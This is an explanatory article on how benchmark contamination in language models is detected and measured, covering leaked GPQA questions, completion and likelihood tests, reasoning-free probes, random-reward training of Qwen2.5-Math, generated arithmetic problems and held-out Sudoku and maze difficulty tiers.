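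Reworded questions cause the opposite problem, as a case from July 2026 shows. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, a model with 30 billion parameters. One of its training datasets was meant to contain reworded questions from the training portions of 25 benchmarks, but it also contained reworded questions from GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, in English and in machine-translated German. The team's program selected data by label, and GPQA's publishers distribute the whole test under the default label "train", although it has no training portion.

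The team tracked the model's scores throughout training and noticed nothing unusual. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the test, rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4% in the phase that included the leaked questions. Accuracy on a programming test rose by 18.3 points in the same phase, so the 11-point gain on GPQA-Diamond did not stand out, and some of it may have been real improvement. Shortly after the release, people outside the team found the questions by reading the published dataset. If the team had kept the data private, the leak would probably have gone unnoticed.

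Droste and colleagues withdrew the GPQA scores and found three more test sets in the training data with the same labelling problem. They now check each dataset against a list of approved training portions and search the final data for text that overlaps with their tests. The list would have prevented this leak, but the overlap search might well have missed it because the questions were reworded.

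### Completing a truncated question

A tester without the training data can check whether the model can recite the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this method on Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from China. Other groups had reported that these models got better at mathematics even when reinforcement learning rewarded random or wrong answers, but that Meta's Llama models did not. Wu and colleagues suspected that the training was helping Qwen2.5 retrieve answers it had memorised.

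The researchers gave each model the first 60% of a question, let it continue, and checked whether it reproduced the remaining 40% exactly and whether its continuation contained the right answer. They compared results on MATH-500, a widely available set of 500 competition problems, with results on the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which came out after the models.

| Model | Test | Rest of question reproduced exactly | Correct answer given |
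|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 1.0% |

This is strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math had trained on many of the MATH-500 questions. If it were good at guessing how mathematics questions end, it should have completed some of the new ones too. If the MATH-500 endings were easy to guess, Llama should have done better on them. On newly generated arithmetic, which no model could have memorised, random rewards no longer produced reliable gains.

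The results depend on how much of each question the model is given. When Wu and colleagues supplied 80% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math completed 5 of the 30 questions in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held after Qwen2.5-Math was released, and Llama completed 3. With 60% of the text, neither completed any. Some endings are short enough to guess, so a tester should cut the questions early and include a control model. The extent of the leak also varied between benchmarks. From 60% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math completed 6 of the 30 questions in AIME 2024 but only 1 of 272 in Minerva Math.

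Similar prompting works on closed models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of a benchmark of 500 software problems, each taken from a real public project. In February 2026, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying the prompts to draw out memorised details. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, reproduced a programmer's comment from the original code word for word.

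GPT-5 could see the solutions while it asked the questions, so it could have revealed some of them. OpenAI used a second model to check for this. Some fixes are also partly guessable. In one example, the prompt included a hint that a login function should not query the database when the username is missing, and GPT-5.2 produced a fix that checks for a missing username or password. Only the password check goes beyond the hint. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 solutions the models remembered, so the audit shows that solutions leaked but not how much this raised scores.

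The same audit also found flaws that lower scores. Of 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model had failed to solve consistently, 59.4% had serious flaws, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder leaks. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks were broken too.

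Hard Sudokus are well suited to a completion test. A tester could give a model the first 45 characters of a published 81-character puzzle and ask for the rest. Nothing in the first five rows determines which cells further down contain clues, so the chance of guessing them all is negligible. One exact completion would be good evidence that the model had seen that puzzle. The tester would have to ask for the clues, not the solution, because a model can work out the solution by logic.

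A model's failure to reproduce a puzzle would be much weaker evidence that the puzzle was absent from its training data. Models reproduce text more reliably when it appears many times in their training data, and most of the forum's 2 million puzzles are obscure strings of digits and dots. The model might also have seen the puzzle in a different format from the one in the prompt.

### Measuring likelihood

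A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training on a text raises the probability the model assigns to that text. If the model assigns a much higher probability to the exact wording of a test question than to close variants with the same meaning, it has probably trained on that wording.

One such test, DPCC, creates altered versions of each question. It marks a question as suspicious if fewer than 10% of its altered versions are more probable than the original. It classifies the benchmark as contaminated if it marks more than 85% of the questions.

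*The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao et al., 2026) tested DPCC on Qwen2.5-Math and DeepSeek-Math, two models whose developers had confirmed training on questions from GSM8K and MATH (the larger collection behind MATH-500). DPCC should have classified both sets as contaminated for both models, but it missed all four cases. Its results ranged from 5.2% for DeepSeek-Math on GSM8K to 73.0% for Qwen2.5-Math on MATH, all below the threshold for contamination. A lower threshold would have caught some of them, but when the researchers reworded the questions, the highest result fell to 19.1%.

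Rewording also weakened the completion test. Given 40% of each question and 16 attempts, Qwen2.5-Math correctly answered 38.6% of the original MATH questions but only 19.1% of the reworded ones. Both tests mainly detect memory of exact wording, but a model can benefit from a leaked question without remembering how it was phrased.

### Removing the reasoning

Lan and colleagues developed the Zero-CoT Probe, a test that is less sensitive to wording. It removes the chain of thought, so the model has to answer immediately. A strong model may solve a question by reasoning even if it has never seen the question before, so a correct answer after written reasoning is weak evidence that it remembered the answer. When the model can't write out its reasoning, remembering the answer is a much bigger advantage.

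The tester starts an open-weight model's response with "The final answer is:" so that the model has to continue with the answer. If a closed model doesn't allow this, the tester can only instruct it to give just the answer.

Some models can do short calculations without writing anything down, so the method needs a comparison. Lan and colleagues made a new version of each question with the same structure but a different story and different numbers. One original question asks for the average number of pages per book in a 12-inch stack of 6 books with 80 pages to the inch, which is 160. The altered version has a 15-inch stack of 5 notebooks with 90 pages to the inch, so the answer is 270. The two questions are equally difficult, but remembering "160" doesn't help with the second.

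The table gives the percentage of correct answers without reasoning. GSM1K is a control, because its publishers released it after both models' training cutoffs.

| Model | Test | Altered numbers | Original | Reworded, same numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | GSM8K | 21.7 | 29.7 | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-Math | MATH | 20.4 | 37.3 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | MATH | 31.3 | 49.3 | 43.1 |
| DeepSeek-Math | GSM1K | 18.3 | 16.0 | not listed |
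| Qwen2.5-Math | GSM1K | 22.2 | 23.3 | not listed |

Both models did better on the questions they had trained on than on the altered versions, and much of the advantage remained after rewording. On GSM1K there was no significant difference. These models had trained on the original wording, but in a disguised leak the training data contain the reworded version. Lan and colleagues therefore also trained two models on reworded copies of half a test set. The method detected the leak in that half and found little or no evidence of a leak in the other half.

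The researchers convert the gap into a score they call contamination confidence. They first calculate a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no contamination. For p below about 0.37, they then compute

B = 1 / (−e · p · ln p) and C = B / (B + 1)

For p = 0.05, B is about 2.5 and C about 0.71. For larger p-values, they set C to 0.5, which means no evidence of contamination. B is an upper bound on how strongly the p-value can favour contamination, and the formula assumes that contamination was as likely as not to begin with. Despite its name, a C of 0.71 therefore means that the probability of contamination is at most 71%, and this limit is lower if contamination was less likely to begin with.

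### Why a negative test doesn't clear a model

All these tests miss some leaks, so a negative result should only slightly lower a reader's estimate of the chance that a model is contaminated. If that chance is 50% before testing, and the test detects 40% of contaminated models and gives no false positives, a negative result lowers it to 0.30/0.80, or 37.5%.

The detection rate may be lower for reasoning models. In experiments described in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers deliberately contaminated models and then trained them further with reinforcement learning. They measured how often each detection method ranked a leaked question above an unseen one, where 50% is no better than chance. After 156 steps of reinforcement learning, the average was 47.3% for a method that compares the likelihood of slightly altered questions, 52.9%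 for one that looks for suspiciously similar answers, and 54.7% for one that looks for verbatim recall.

The researchers conclude that more reinforcement learning hides the evidence better, but the effect on these three methods is small and inconsistent. After the reinforcement learning, the first two lost about three points, while verbatim recall gained two. All three were already close to chance beforehand, so they would have been of little use even without it.

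Small leaks are also hard to detect by comparing averages. Suppose that 10% of a test has leaked and that, without reasoning, a model answers 60% of the leaked questions and 20% of the others correctly. Its average on the original test would be only 4 points higher than on an altered version, a difference that could easily go undetected with a few hundred questions. A leak this small would usually affect the final score less than a larger one would, but it could still reverse a close ranking.

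None of the four methods is designed to detect task contamination. A model trained on ten million other Sudokus would not have memorised the test puzzles or their answers, so it could pass all four checks.

### What outsiders can do with closed models

Outsiders can't check most frontier models for text overlap because they don't have the training data. Likelihood tests require the probability of every token in a text, which developers of closed models seldom provide. Testers can remove the reasoning only in a weaker form, by instructing the model to answer immediately. Lan and colleagues found that closed models followed this instruction, but they warn that it may stop working as developers train models more heavily to reason step by step. A model with hidden reasoning could also work through a problem before its visible answer, and the tester might not know.

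Developers could settle much of the contamination question for Sudoku-Extreme by searching their training data for the test puzzles in standard form and publishing the number of matches. They would not have to release the data.

Outsiders can still compare a model's accuracy on the published puzzles with its accuracy on relabelled versions. A relabelled Sudoku has the same logical structure as the original, so it is a closer match to it than a word problem with new numbers is to its original. GPT-6 Astra cost $1.42 per puzzle in October, so running 200 originals and 200 relabelled copies at that price would cost about $570. A clear drop in accuracy on the relabelled copies would suggest that the model had memorised answers.

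The comparison would be more sensitive with reasoning switched off, where possible. A language model is very unlikely to solve a hard Sudoku without working, so even a few immediate, correct solutions to the published puzzles would be suspicious if the model failed on the relabelled versions. Equal scores would be less informative, because a developer who used augmentation may have trained the model on relabelled copies too.

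## Newly generated arithmetic problems

Arithmetic spares a tester most of the searching that Sudoku requires to find out whether a model trained on a published problem. A program can multiply two random numbers to produce a new problem with a known answer. Programs can generate new Sudokus too, but random ones tend to be easy, so the hard benchmarks rely on collected lists. A tester can make multiplication problems harder by using longer numbers.

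### How long the numbers need to be

Generating new problems gives little protection against contamination when the numbers are short. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and a text file listing every product, in lines such as "483 × 617 = 298,011", would take up about 17 megabytes. The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models, is almost 50,000 times as large, so a developer could include the whole table in training data without noticing.

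There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers. If a model's training data contained a trillion different ten-digit multiplications, far more than anyone is likely to have collected, the chance that any problem in a random test of 1,000 had leaked would still be about 1 in 40,000, counting copies with the two numbers swapped. In the earlier formula, c (the share of leaked items) is therefore practically zero, and the model's score is its accuracy on unseen problems.

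This only works if the numbers are random, since people write 1,234,567,890 far more often than most ten-digit numbers. Testers also need to count the possible problems correctly. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) generates new problems for 44 tasks and puts the number of possible instances above 10¹⁵ for each. That holds easily for its sums, which have at least eight numbers between −1,000 and 1,000. For the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving stacked discs between three pegs, it gives a figure above 10¹⁸. But its stated ranges (3 to 12 discs, a random starting position and a letter for each peg) seem to allow only about 12 billion legal puzzles, and fewer than 800,000 if the letters are ignored, as they should be, because renaming a peg doesn't create a new problem.

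Long random numbers don't rule out task contamination. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers breaks down into 100 single-digit products and many additions and carries, and every language model has been trained on examples of these steps. A model may also have been trained on thousands of other long multiplications. Srivastava and colleagues accept this and count what a model learns from similar problems as genuine learning.

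### Common and rare numbers

An early study, *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022), showed how much exposure to numbers in training can matter when the numbers are short. It tested GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters trained on the Pile, on multiplying numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50, and counted how often each number occurred in the training text.

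With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J-6B got 35.9% of the products right. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of first numbers than for the rarest tenth, and it differed by more than 20 points even between 23 and 24. When the researchers ranked problems by how often the first number appeared within a few words of the correct answer, the gap between the top and bottom tenths grew to 89.9 points. For addition, the model got 88.2% of the answers right, and the gap between common and rare first numbers was 16.8 points.

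This pattern suggests recall, but common numbers are also often small or round, and multiplying by 10 is easier than multiplying by 87. Even the "rare" numbers typically appeared millions of times. Given eight examples, the model was nearly perfect at converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, and frequency hardly mattered.

The multiplication test also had only 5,000 possible problems, so the training text could have contained most of them. The model answered without writing out its working. The study is good evidence that scores on two-digit arithmetic partly reflect exposure during training, but it doesn't show how a 2026 model handles ten-digit numbers when it can write out the steps.

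### New and altered word problems

Word problems are harder to generate than bare sums because a program can't easily invent a sensible story. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues therefore paid people to write GSM1K, a new version of the GSM8K school mathematics test. The writers saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. From 2,108 problems, the team removed those on which a second solver reached a different answer, then removed others to make the answers about as large as those in GSM8K, which left 1,205.

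Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, and scores dropped consistently in the Phi and Mistral families. The frontier models of the time scored about the same on both sets of problems.

A drop in score means little if the new test is harder, so Zhang and colleagues compared the difficulty of the two tests. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.83% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 new problems and 4.07 old ones. Two models whose training data predated GSM8K also did about equally well on both tests.

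It is less clear that leaked problems caused the drops. Models that assigned higher probability to the GSM8K text tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops assigned the text fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this model had learned reasoning patterns suited to GSM8K without being trained on the problems themselves. The Llemma models' training data included a few of the problems, according to their developers, but their scores barely dropped.

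A frontier model may have been trained on GSM8K and still show no drop in accuracy on new problems, because it is strong enough to solve others of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues favour this explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for just one of its models.

Another approach keeps a question's story but changes its names and numbers. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and produced 50 new versions of each. Of 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. Accuracy hardly dropped for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation, and also hypothesised that language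 models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

The evidence is weaker than the number of problems suggests, because all 5,000 versions came from the same 100 questions. For a model with 85% accuracy, the score on 100 questions is uncertain by about 7 points either way. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 open models with an analysis that accounts for differences in question difficulty. Only 8 models showed a statistically significant change.

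They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges similar. This difference explained half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the effect was no longer significant under any of four alternative prompts. The original results therefore can't support a general conclusion about how language models reason. However, with only 100 templates, the analysis could still miss a small drop, so it doesn't rule out contamination in the other models.

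The best-known result from GSM-Symbolic is a drop in accuracy of up to 65 points when a question includes an irrelevant detail. The drop seems to result largely from flaws in the questions. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 945 questions with details added by a language model, and found a drop about as large as in the original paper. But when GPT-5.5 checked the added details, it classified only 117 as irrelevant. One rejected detail was that three of a player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers, which could well change the total. On the 117 questions that passed the check, accuracy fell by at most 2 points, which is within the margin of error.

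GPT-4o was also in the original study, so better models can't explain the difference. The sample is small, and this isn't an exact replication because the original questions with irrelevant details are not public. But it does show how easily altering a problem can turn it into a different one. Multiplication problems avoid this because they have no story to misread, and a tester can match their difficulty by using numbers of the same length.

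### RandomCalculation

Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math could reproduce many MATH-500 questions from memory. They also built a test that it could not have memorised, using a generator called RandomCalculation that produces arithmetic expressions of a chosen length.

It starts with whole numbers from 0 to 100 and with fractions, squares and cubes made from them. These count as expressions with zero steps. To make an expression with i steps, the program takes one with j steps and another with i − 1 − j steps, and joins them by randomly adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing. The join adds one step, which brings the total to i. The researchers generated 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps. This is one of their five-step problems:

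45² − (94/6) ÷ ((76/4) ÷ (19/5) − 35³) + 81²

The answer is about 8,586.000365. Five operations join the parts, but the solver must also calculate three fractions and three powers, so the problem takes 11 calculations.

Wu and colleagues plot accuracy by length for the Qwen2.5 models only. With the chat template, which marks the text as a user's message, accuracy declined gradually as the problems got longer. Without the template, accuracy peaked at three steps and then declined. One-step problems should be the easiest, so the scores on short problems probably reflect the prompt format as well as arithmetic. Even a model that calculates properly should be less accurate on longer problems, because errors accumulate. If each calculation is right 98% of the time, 11 calculations will all be right only 80% of the time.

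### Training with random rewards

RandomCalculation was created mainly to investigate why Qwen2.5 models improved even when reinforcement learning rewarded their attempts at random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones.

Wu and colleagues reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-Math, whose accuracy on MATH-500 rose noticeably after training with random rewards or with rewards for matching a common wrong answer. The same rewards barely changed Llama 3.1's accuracy or lowered it.

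The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Math and Llama on RandomCalculation, using 700 problems for training and 300 for testing at each of two lengths, five steps and ten. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math improved steadily, until its typical answer was better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random or wrong rewards, the gains were small and unstable at five steps and mostly gone at ten. When the researchers rewarded every wrong answer and no correct ones, performance collapsed. Llama never beat the best of 16 attempts by its untrained version, even with correct rewards, and it got worse with random or wrong ones.

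These results measure how close the answers were, not how many were right. The exact answers often have many decimal places, so a model would almost never earn a reward for an exact match. Wu and colleagues gave partial credit instead. For a model's answer a and the true answer b, the reward is

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In the five-step example, a model that ignored the middle term and answered 8,586 would score above 0.999. An answer of 8,587 would score about 0.50.

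### Does contamination explain the gains?

Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math retrieve memorised answers. They argue that if the gains came from mathematical strength, random rewards should also have worked on the new problems in RandomCalculation. But MATH-500 and RandomCalculation differ in more than contamination. MATH-500 consists of competition questions marked right or wrong, while RandomCalculation consists of bare expressions, with answers scored by how close they are to the correct value.

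The prompt format could also explain much of the gain. Before any extra training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the chat template and 72.2% without it. This 21.6-point difference is almost the same as the reported gain from random rewards. Training may therefore have helped mainly by adapting the model to an unfamiliar format. Wu and colleagues accept that much of the gain came from adapting to the template, but interpret the recovered accuracy as recall.

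They also propose that random rewards reinforce whatever the model is already confident about, because the training method limits how much an update can change a token's probability. In their example, the limit is 20% either way. A token with a probability of 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6, and random pushes in both directions roughly cancel out. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit has any effect and the probability tends to drift upwards. The model could be confident about a memorised answer, but it could equally be confident about a well-practised method.

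*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that these limits explain the gains, but notes that the developers of Qwen2.5-Math acknowledged possible contamination from MATH.

Evidence from inside the model supports the view that memory plays a role. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, found that as Qwen2.5-Math trained with incorrect rewards, it assigned higher probabilities to the MATH-500 answers but lower ones to the text as a whole. Both probabilities fell in Llama and in OLMo 2, an open model whose training data is public. The researchers could also raise or lower Qwen2.5-Math's performance on contaminated questions by strengthening or weakening certain neurons. However, they treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before the training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what they wanted to show.

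The best evidence that contamination is not the whole explanation comes from Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They used random rewards to train copies of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its original training, and tested them on newly generated school-style problems. The table shows average results for two copies, one from the end of the main training stage and one from shortly afterwards, when the developers had begun adding selected, task-focused data.

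| Copy of OLMo 2 | Accuracy before | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| End of main training | 2.5% | 4.3 points |
| Early in the next stage | 13.5% | 26.8 points |

Four of the eight runs with the later copy reached between 59.0% and 77.5%. The model can't have memorised these problems, so random rewards can produce large gains without a leak. But the effect varied widely across twelve copies from the later stage, from an average loss of 11.8 points to an average gain of 26.8. The average change exceeded 10 points for only three copies.

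In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a maths problem. Accuracy rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The model can't have learned arithmetic from meaningless questions and random rewards, so the training must have brought out an ability it already had. That ability may well have come from practice on task-focused data, since the large gains first appeared after such data did.

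Whether contamination caused Qwen2.5-Math's gains from random rewards is still open, and some mixture of recall, format and practice seems likely.

The more important result for comparisons with small networks is that models with the same initial score can differ widely after training. Two copies of OLMo 2 each solved 3.5% of the new problems at first. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run of one copy solved 8.5% and the best run of the other solved 55%. Researchers usually test frontier models without such training, so even on completely new problems their scores aren't directly comparable with those of small specialised models.

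### Small arithmetic models against large ones

Two early comparisons illustrate the problem. In 2023, the MathGLM paper reported that a model with 2 billion parameters could do multi-digit arithmetic with almost 100% accuracy, while GPT-4 got only 4.3% of multi-digit multiplications right. The Goat paper, from the same year, reported that a fine-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion parameters beat GPT-4 at arithmetic. Both models are much larger than the puzzle networks, though probably much smaller than GPT-4.

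Neither result depends on memorised test problems, since programs can generate new long sums as needed. But the specialised models had trained on large numbers of similar problems in a fixed format, and Goat had also learned to break long multiplications into simpler steps. GPT-4 had no such preparation. The comparisons show that focused training can make up for a large difference in size, but not which design would learn arithmetic better from the same examples. GPT-4 is also too old to represent the frontier models of 2026.

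Multiplication is also hard for very small networks. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Bai and colleagues report that a small transformer trained on four-digit multiplications and their answers almost never got the whole product right. It learned when the training examples initially included the intermediate steps, which the researchers then gradually removed. The Qwen copy trained on hard Sudokus without working failed similarly. In both cases, examples of the method seem to matter more than the number of answers the model has seen.

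A frontier model's average score on a broad test may not show how well it multiplies. Srivastava and colleagues report that GPT-5's overall accuracy fell by 16.81% without tools, but that figure covers everything from sums to logic puzzles, so it doesn't show how long the numbers in a multiplication problem can get before GPT-5 starts making mistakes.

Even a test of long multiplication alone needs careful interpretation. One wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong, so two models with nearly the same command of the method can get very different scores. Suppose a ten-digit multiplication takes 200 small steps and the model never checks its work. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it will solve about 82% of the problems, compared with about 13% if it gets each step right 99% of the time.

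Wins by the frontier model are easier to trust on newly generated arithmetic problems than on Sudoku. If it beats a small network on random ten-digit multiplications without a calculator, it must have calculated the products rather than recalled them, however much multiplication it was trained on. This conclusion holds even if its developers publish nothing about the training data. A loss is harder to interpret, because the model may lack a correct method or may make a single error in 200 steps while using one.

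## Tests graded by difficulty and held out from training

A single overall score does not show the difficulty at which a model starts to fail. A tester can find that point by sorting the problems into tiers, each covering a stated range of some difficulty measure, and scoring each tier separately. A tier is held out from a model if none of its problems were available to the model in training. If a network trained only on four-digit multiplications then solves ten-digit ones, it has learned a method that works beyond its training examples.

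### Building a held-out tier

The tester chooses a difficulty measure and sets the boundaries between tiers before running any model. A program then generates instances, and a solver rates each one and confirms that it has only one solution. Next, the tester converts the instances to a standard form, as in a search for leaked Sudokus, and removes any that are equivalent. This check must also cover neighbouring tiers, because equivalent puzzles can land in different ones. For example, a solver might need two guesses for one Sudoku and three for a relabelled copy, because relabelling changes the order in which it tries the digits.

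The small model then trains without the chosen tiers. Researchers should also avoid using those tiers to choose between versions of the model. On Maze-Hard, for example, Davis and colleagues evaluated many saved copies of each small network and reported the one with the best score on the test mazes. None of the networks had trained on those mazes, but picking the copy with the best test score tends to inflate the reported score.

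Finally, each tier gets its own score. *SudokuDiT-Extreme-1k*, by tchauffi, reports results this way for a network of 1.28 million parameters trained on 1,000 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles and augmented copies of them. The network fills in the cells it is most confident about, rereads the grid and repeats. If the finished grid breaks a rule, the network can try again. The table gives the share of test puzzles solved in each tier, based on how many guesses a solver program needs.

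| Attempts allowed | All puzzles | 0–2 guesses | 3–9 guesses | 10 or more guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.7% | 75.2% | 11.1% | 3.9% |
| 64 | 60.4% | 97.6% | 53.8% | 46.8% |

The same network would score much higher on a sample with more easy puzzles. These figures imply that about a quarter of the test puzzles are in the easiest tier and almost two-thirds are in the hardest. With one attempt, the network earns about 19 of its 22.7 points on the easiest tier.

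GPT-6 Astra solved 34 of 50 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles in October 2026. If that sample had the usual mix of difficulties, about 18 of the puzzles were in the two easier tiers, so the model must have solved at least about 16 of the hardest ones. This is an estimate, because Davis and colleagues give one overall Sudoku score for each frontier model.

### Choosing a difficulty measure

Researchers often measure a Sudoku's difficulty by counting the guesses a solver program makes. Wang and colleagues used the solver tdoku, which averages 22 guesses per puzzle on Sudoku-Extreme but 0.45 on Sudoku-Bench, a collection of recent handmade puzzles. The number of clues is a worse measure, because a puzzle with few clues is not necessarily hard. A Sudoku needs at least 17 clues to have a single solution, and Wang and colleagues note that 17 are enough only if they overlap very little in what they reveal,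 which tends to leave many direct routes to the answer. Difficulty also depends on where the blanks are. A grid with randomly placed blanks is much easier than a Sudoku-Extreme puzzle with the same number.

A guess count depends on the solver as well as the puzzle. Because tdoku uses logic to avoid many guesses, a simpler solver would need more for the same grid. The count also leaves out deductions that are hard to spot but involve no guessing. The low count for Sudoku-Bench therefore doesn't prove that its puzzles are easy for people or language models.

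The usual measure of a maze's difficulty is the length of its shortest route, which is over 110 steps in Maze-Hard. Wang and colleagues chose this measure because a standard parallel search takes time proportional to the length of the route. But a long corridor without junctions adds steps and no decisions, so two mazes with equally long routes can differ in difficulty.

Puzzle size is the easiest measure of difficulty to control, but it is often the least reliable. Srivastava and colleagues found that accuracy sometimes rose with size. In cryptarithmetic, where each letter in a sum of words stands for a digit, the accuracy of the open model GPT-OSS rose from 78.0% to 90.4% as the words got longer. Longer words may narrow the search by adding constraints.

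### Hard and unseen

Difficulty and novelty are separate properties. Sudoku-Extreme is hard, but anyone can download it with the answers. The frontier models of October 2026 easily solved newly generated Snowflake Sudoku puzzles, which they had not seen before.

Confusing a test's difficulty with its absence from the training data can make a comparison between a small model and a large one meaningless. Suppose researchers train a small network on easy Sudokus and test it on the hardest published ones. The hard puzzles are held out from the network, but a frontier model may have trained on all of them. A table would show the two scores side by side, although the network's score measures how well its method extends to harder puzzles and the frontier model's score may partly measure recall.

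The researchers therefore need a new tier that neither model has seen. They can generate it after the frontier model's training cutoff and keep it out of the small model's training. Or they can keep the test secret, as ARC Prize does with some of its puzzles. They should also report the evidence that neither model has seen the tier, which is the list of training puzzles for the small model and the date the test puzzles were generated for the frontier model.

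Even then, success shows less about the frontier model. The small network was trained on no puzzles in that range of difficulty, so solving them shows that it extended its method to harder puzzles. The frontier model may have been trained on thousands of others that are just as hard, so its success shows only that it can solve new instances.

### Snowflake Sudoku at unfamiliar sizes

Davis and colleagues built held-out tiers for Snowflake Sudoku, a game played on hexagons of six triangular cells. The puzzles range in size from 4 to 10 hexagons. For each puzzle, a program grows a random connected layout, and the constraint solver CVC5 fills it with a valid solution. The program then removes clues as long as CVC5 can confirm that the puzzle still has only one solution.

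A simple solver rates each puzzle by the number of guesses it makes. It fills in every cell where only one digit fits, and every digit that has only one possible cell within a group. When it gets stuck, it guesses in a cell with the fewest options. Davis and colleagues discarded every puzzle that needed no guesses, which was 96% of those with 4 hexagons and 41% of those with 8. The median test puzzle needs three guesses, which isn't comparable with the 22 for Sudoku-Extreme because both the game and the solver are different.

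Holding out whole sizes keeps relabelled or rotated copies of training puzzles out of the test set. Neither change affects the number of hexagons, so a test puzzle with 9 hexagons can't be a copy of a training puzzle with 8.

The researchers trained their small network, LDT, on some puzzle sizes and tested it on larger ones. They also trained the same network to output the finished grid in one step, without LDT's search. The table shows the share of puzzles solved, with wrong answers in brackets. In the remaining cases, LDT ran out of time and gave no answer.

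| Hexagons in test puzzle | LDT, trained on 6–8 | LDT, trained on 4–6 | One-step network, trained on 4–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | not held out | 99.3% (0.7%) | 81.3% (18.7%) |
| 8 | not held out | 93.9% (6.1%) | 51.8% (48.2%) |
| 9 | 100% (0%) | 78.4% (17.4%) | 16.6% (83.4%) |
| 10 | 98.9% (0.4%) | 50.0% (30.9%) | 3.3% (96.7%) |
| All held-out sizes | 99.4% (0.2%) | 77.2% (15.8%) | 32.6% (67.4%) |

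LDT trained on sizes 6 to 8 did almost as well on the larger puzzles. Search accounts for most of this success. Without it, the LDT network solved 78.9% of the puzzles with 9 or 10 hexagons, about the same as the one-step network trained on the same sizes. On the puzzles that need at least 8 guesses, LDT solved 98.5% with search and 63.2% without.

Training on sizes 4 to 6 produced a much weaker solver. At size 10, LDT accepted an incorrect grid for almost a third of the puzzles, though it almost never returned a wrong grid on ordinary Sudoku. Its reliability therefore doesn't extend to puzzles far from its training range.

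Distance from the training sizes may not explain the whole gap between the two versions of LDT. The version trained on sizes 4 to 6 had 1,308 training puzzles, while the other had 2,000. Smaller puzzles also tend to need fewer guesses, so the version trained on them probably had less practice with search.

Davis and colleagues don't report the frontier models' Snowflake scores by size, so those scores can't be compared directly with LDT's on the held-out tiers.

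### When easier puzzles are unfamiliar

Held-out tiers usually contain harder problems than the training set, but a model can also fail on easier ones. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) blanked out one row or one cell of completed Sudokus and gave them to HRM, which had trained on 1,000 very hard puzzles. HRM settled on an answer and kept it for only about 75% of these grids. In one example with a blank row, it had the right solution after two rounds and then replaced correct digits with wrong ones. In rarer cases, it never found the solution even with one blank cell. HRM outputs a whole new grid each round, so it can overwrite the clues too.

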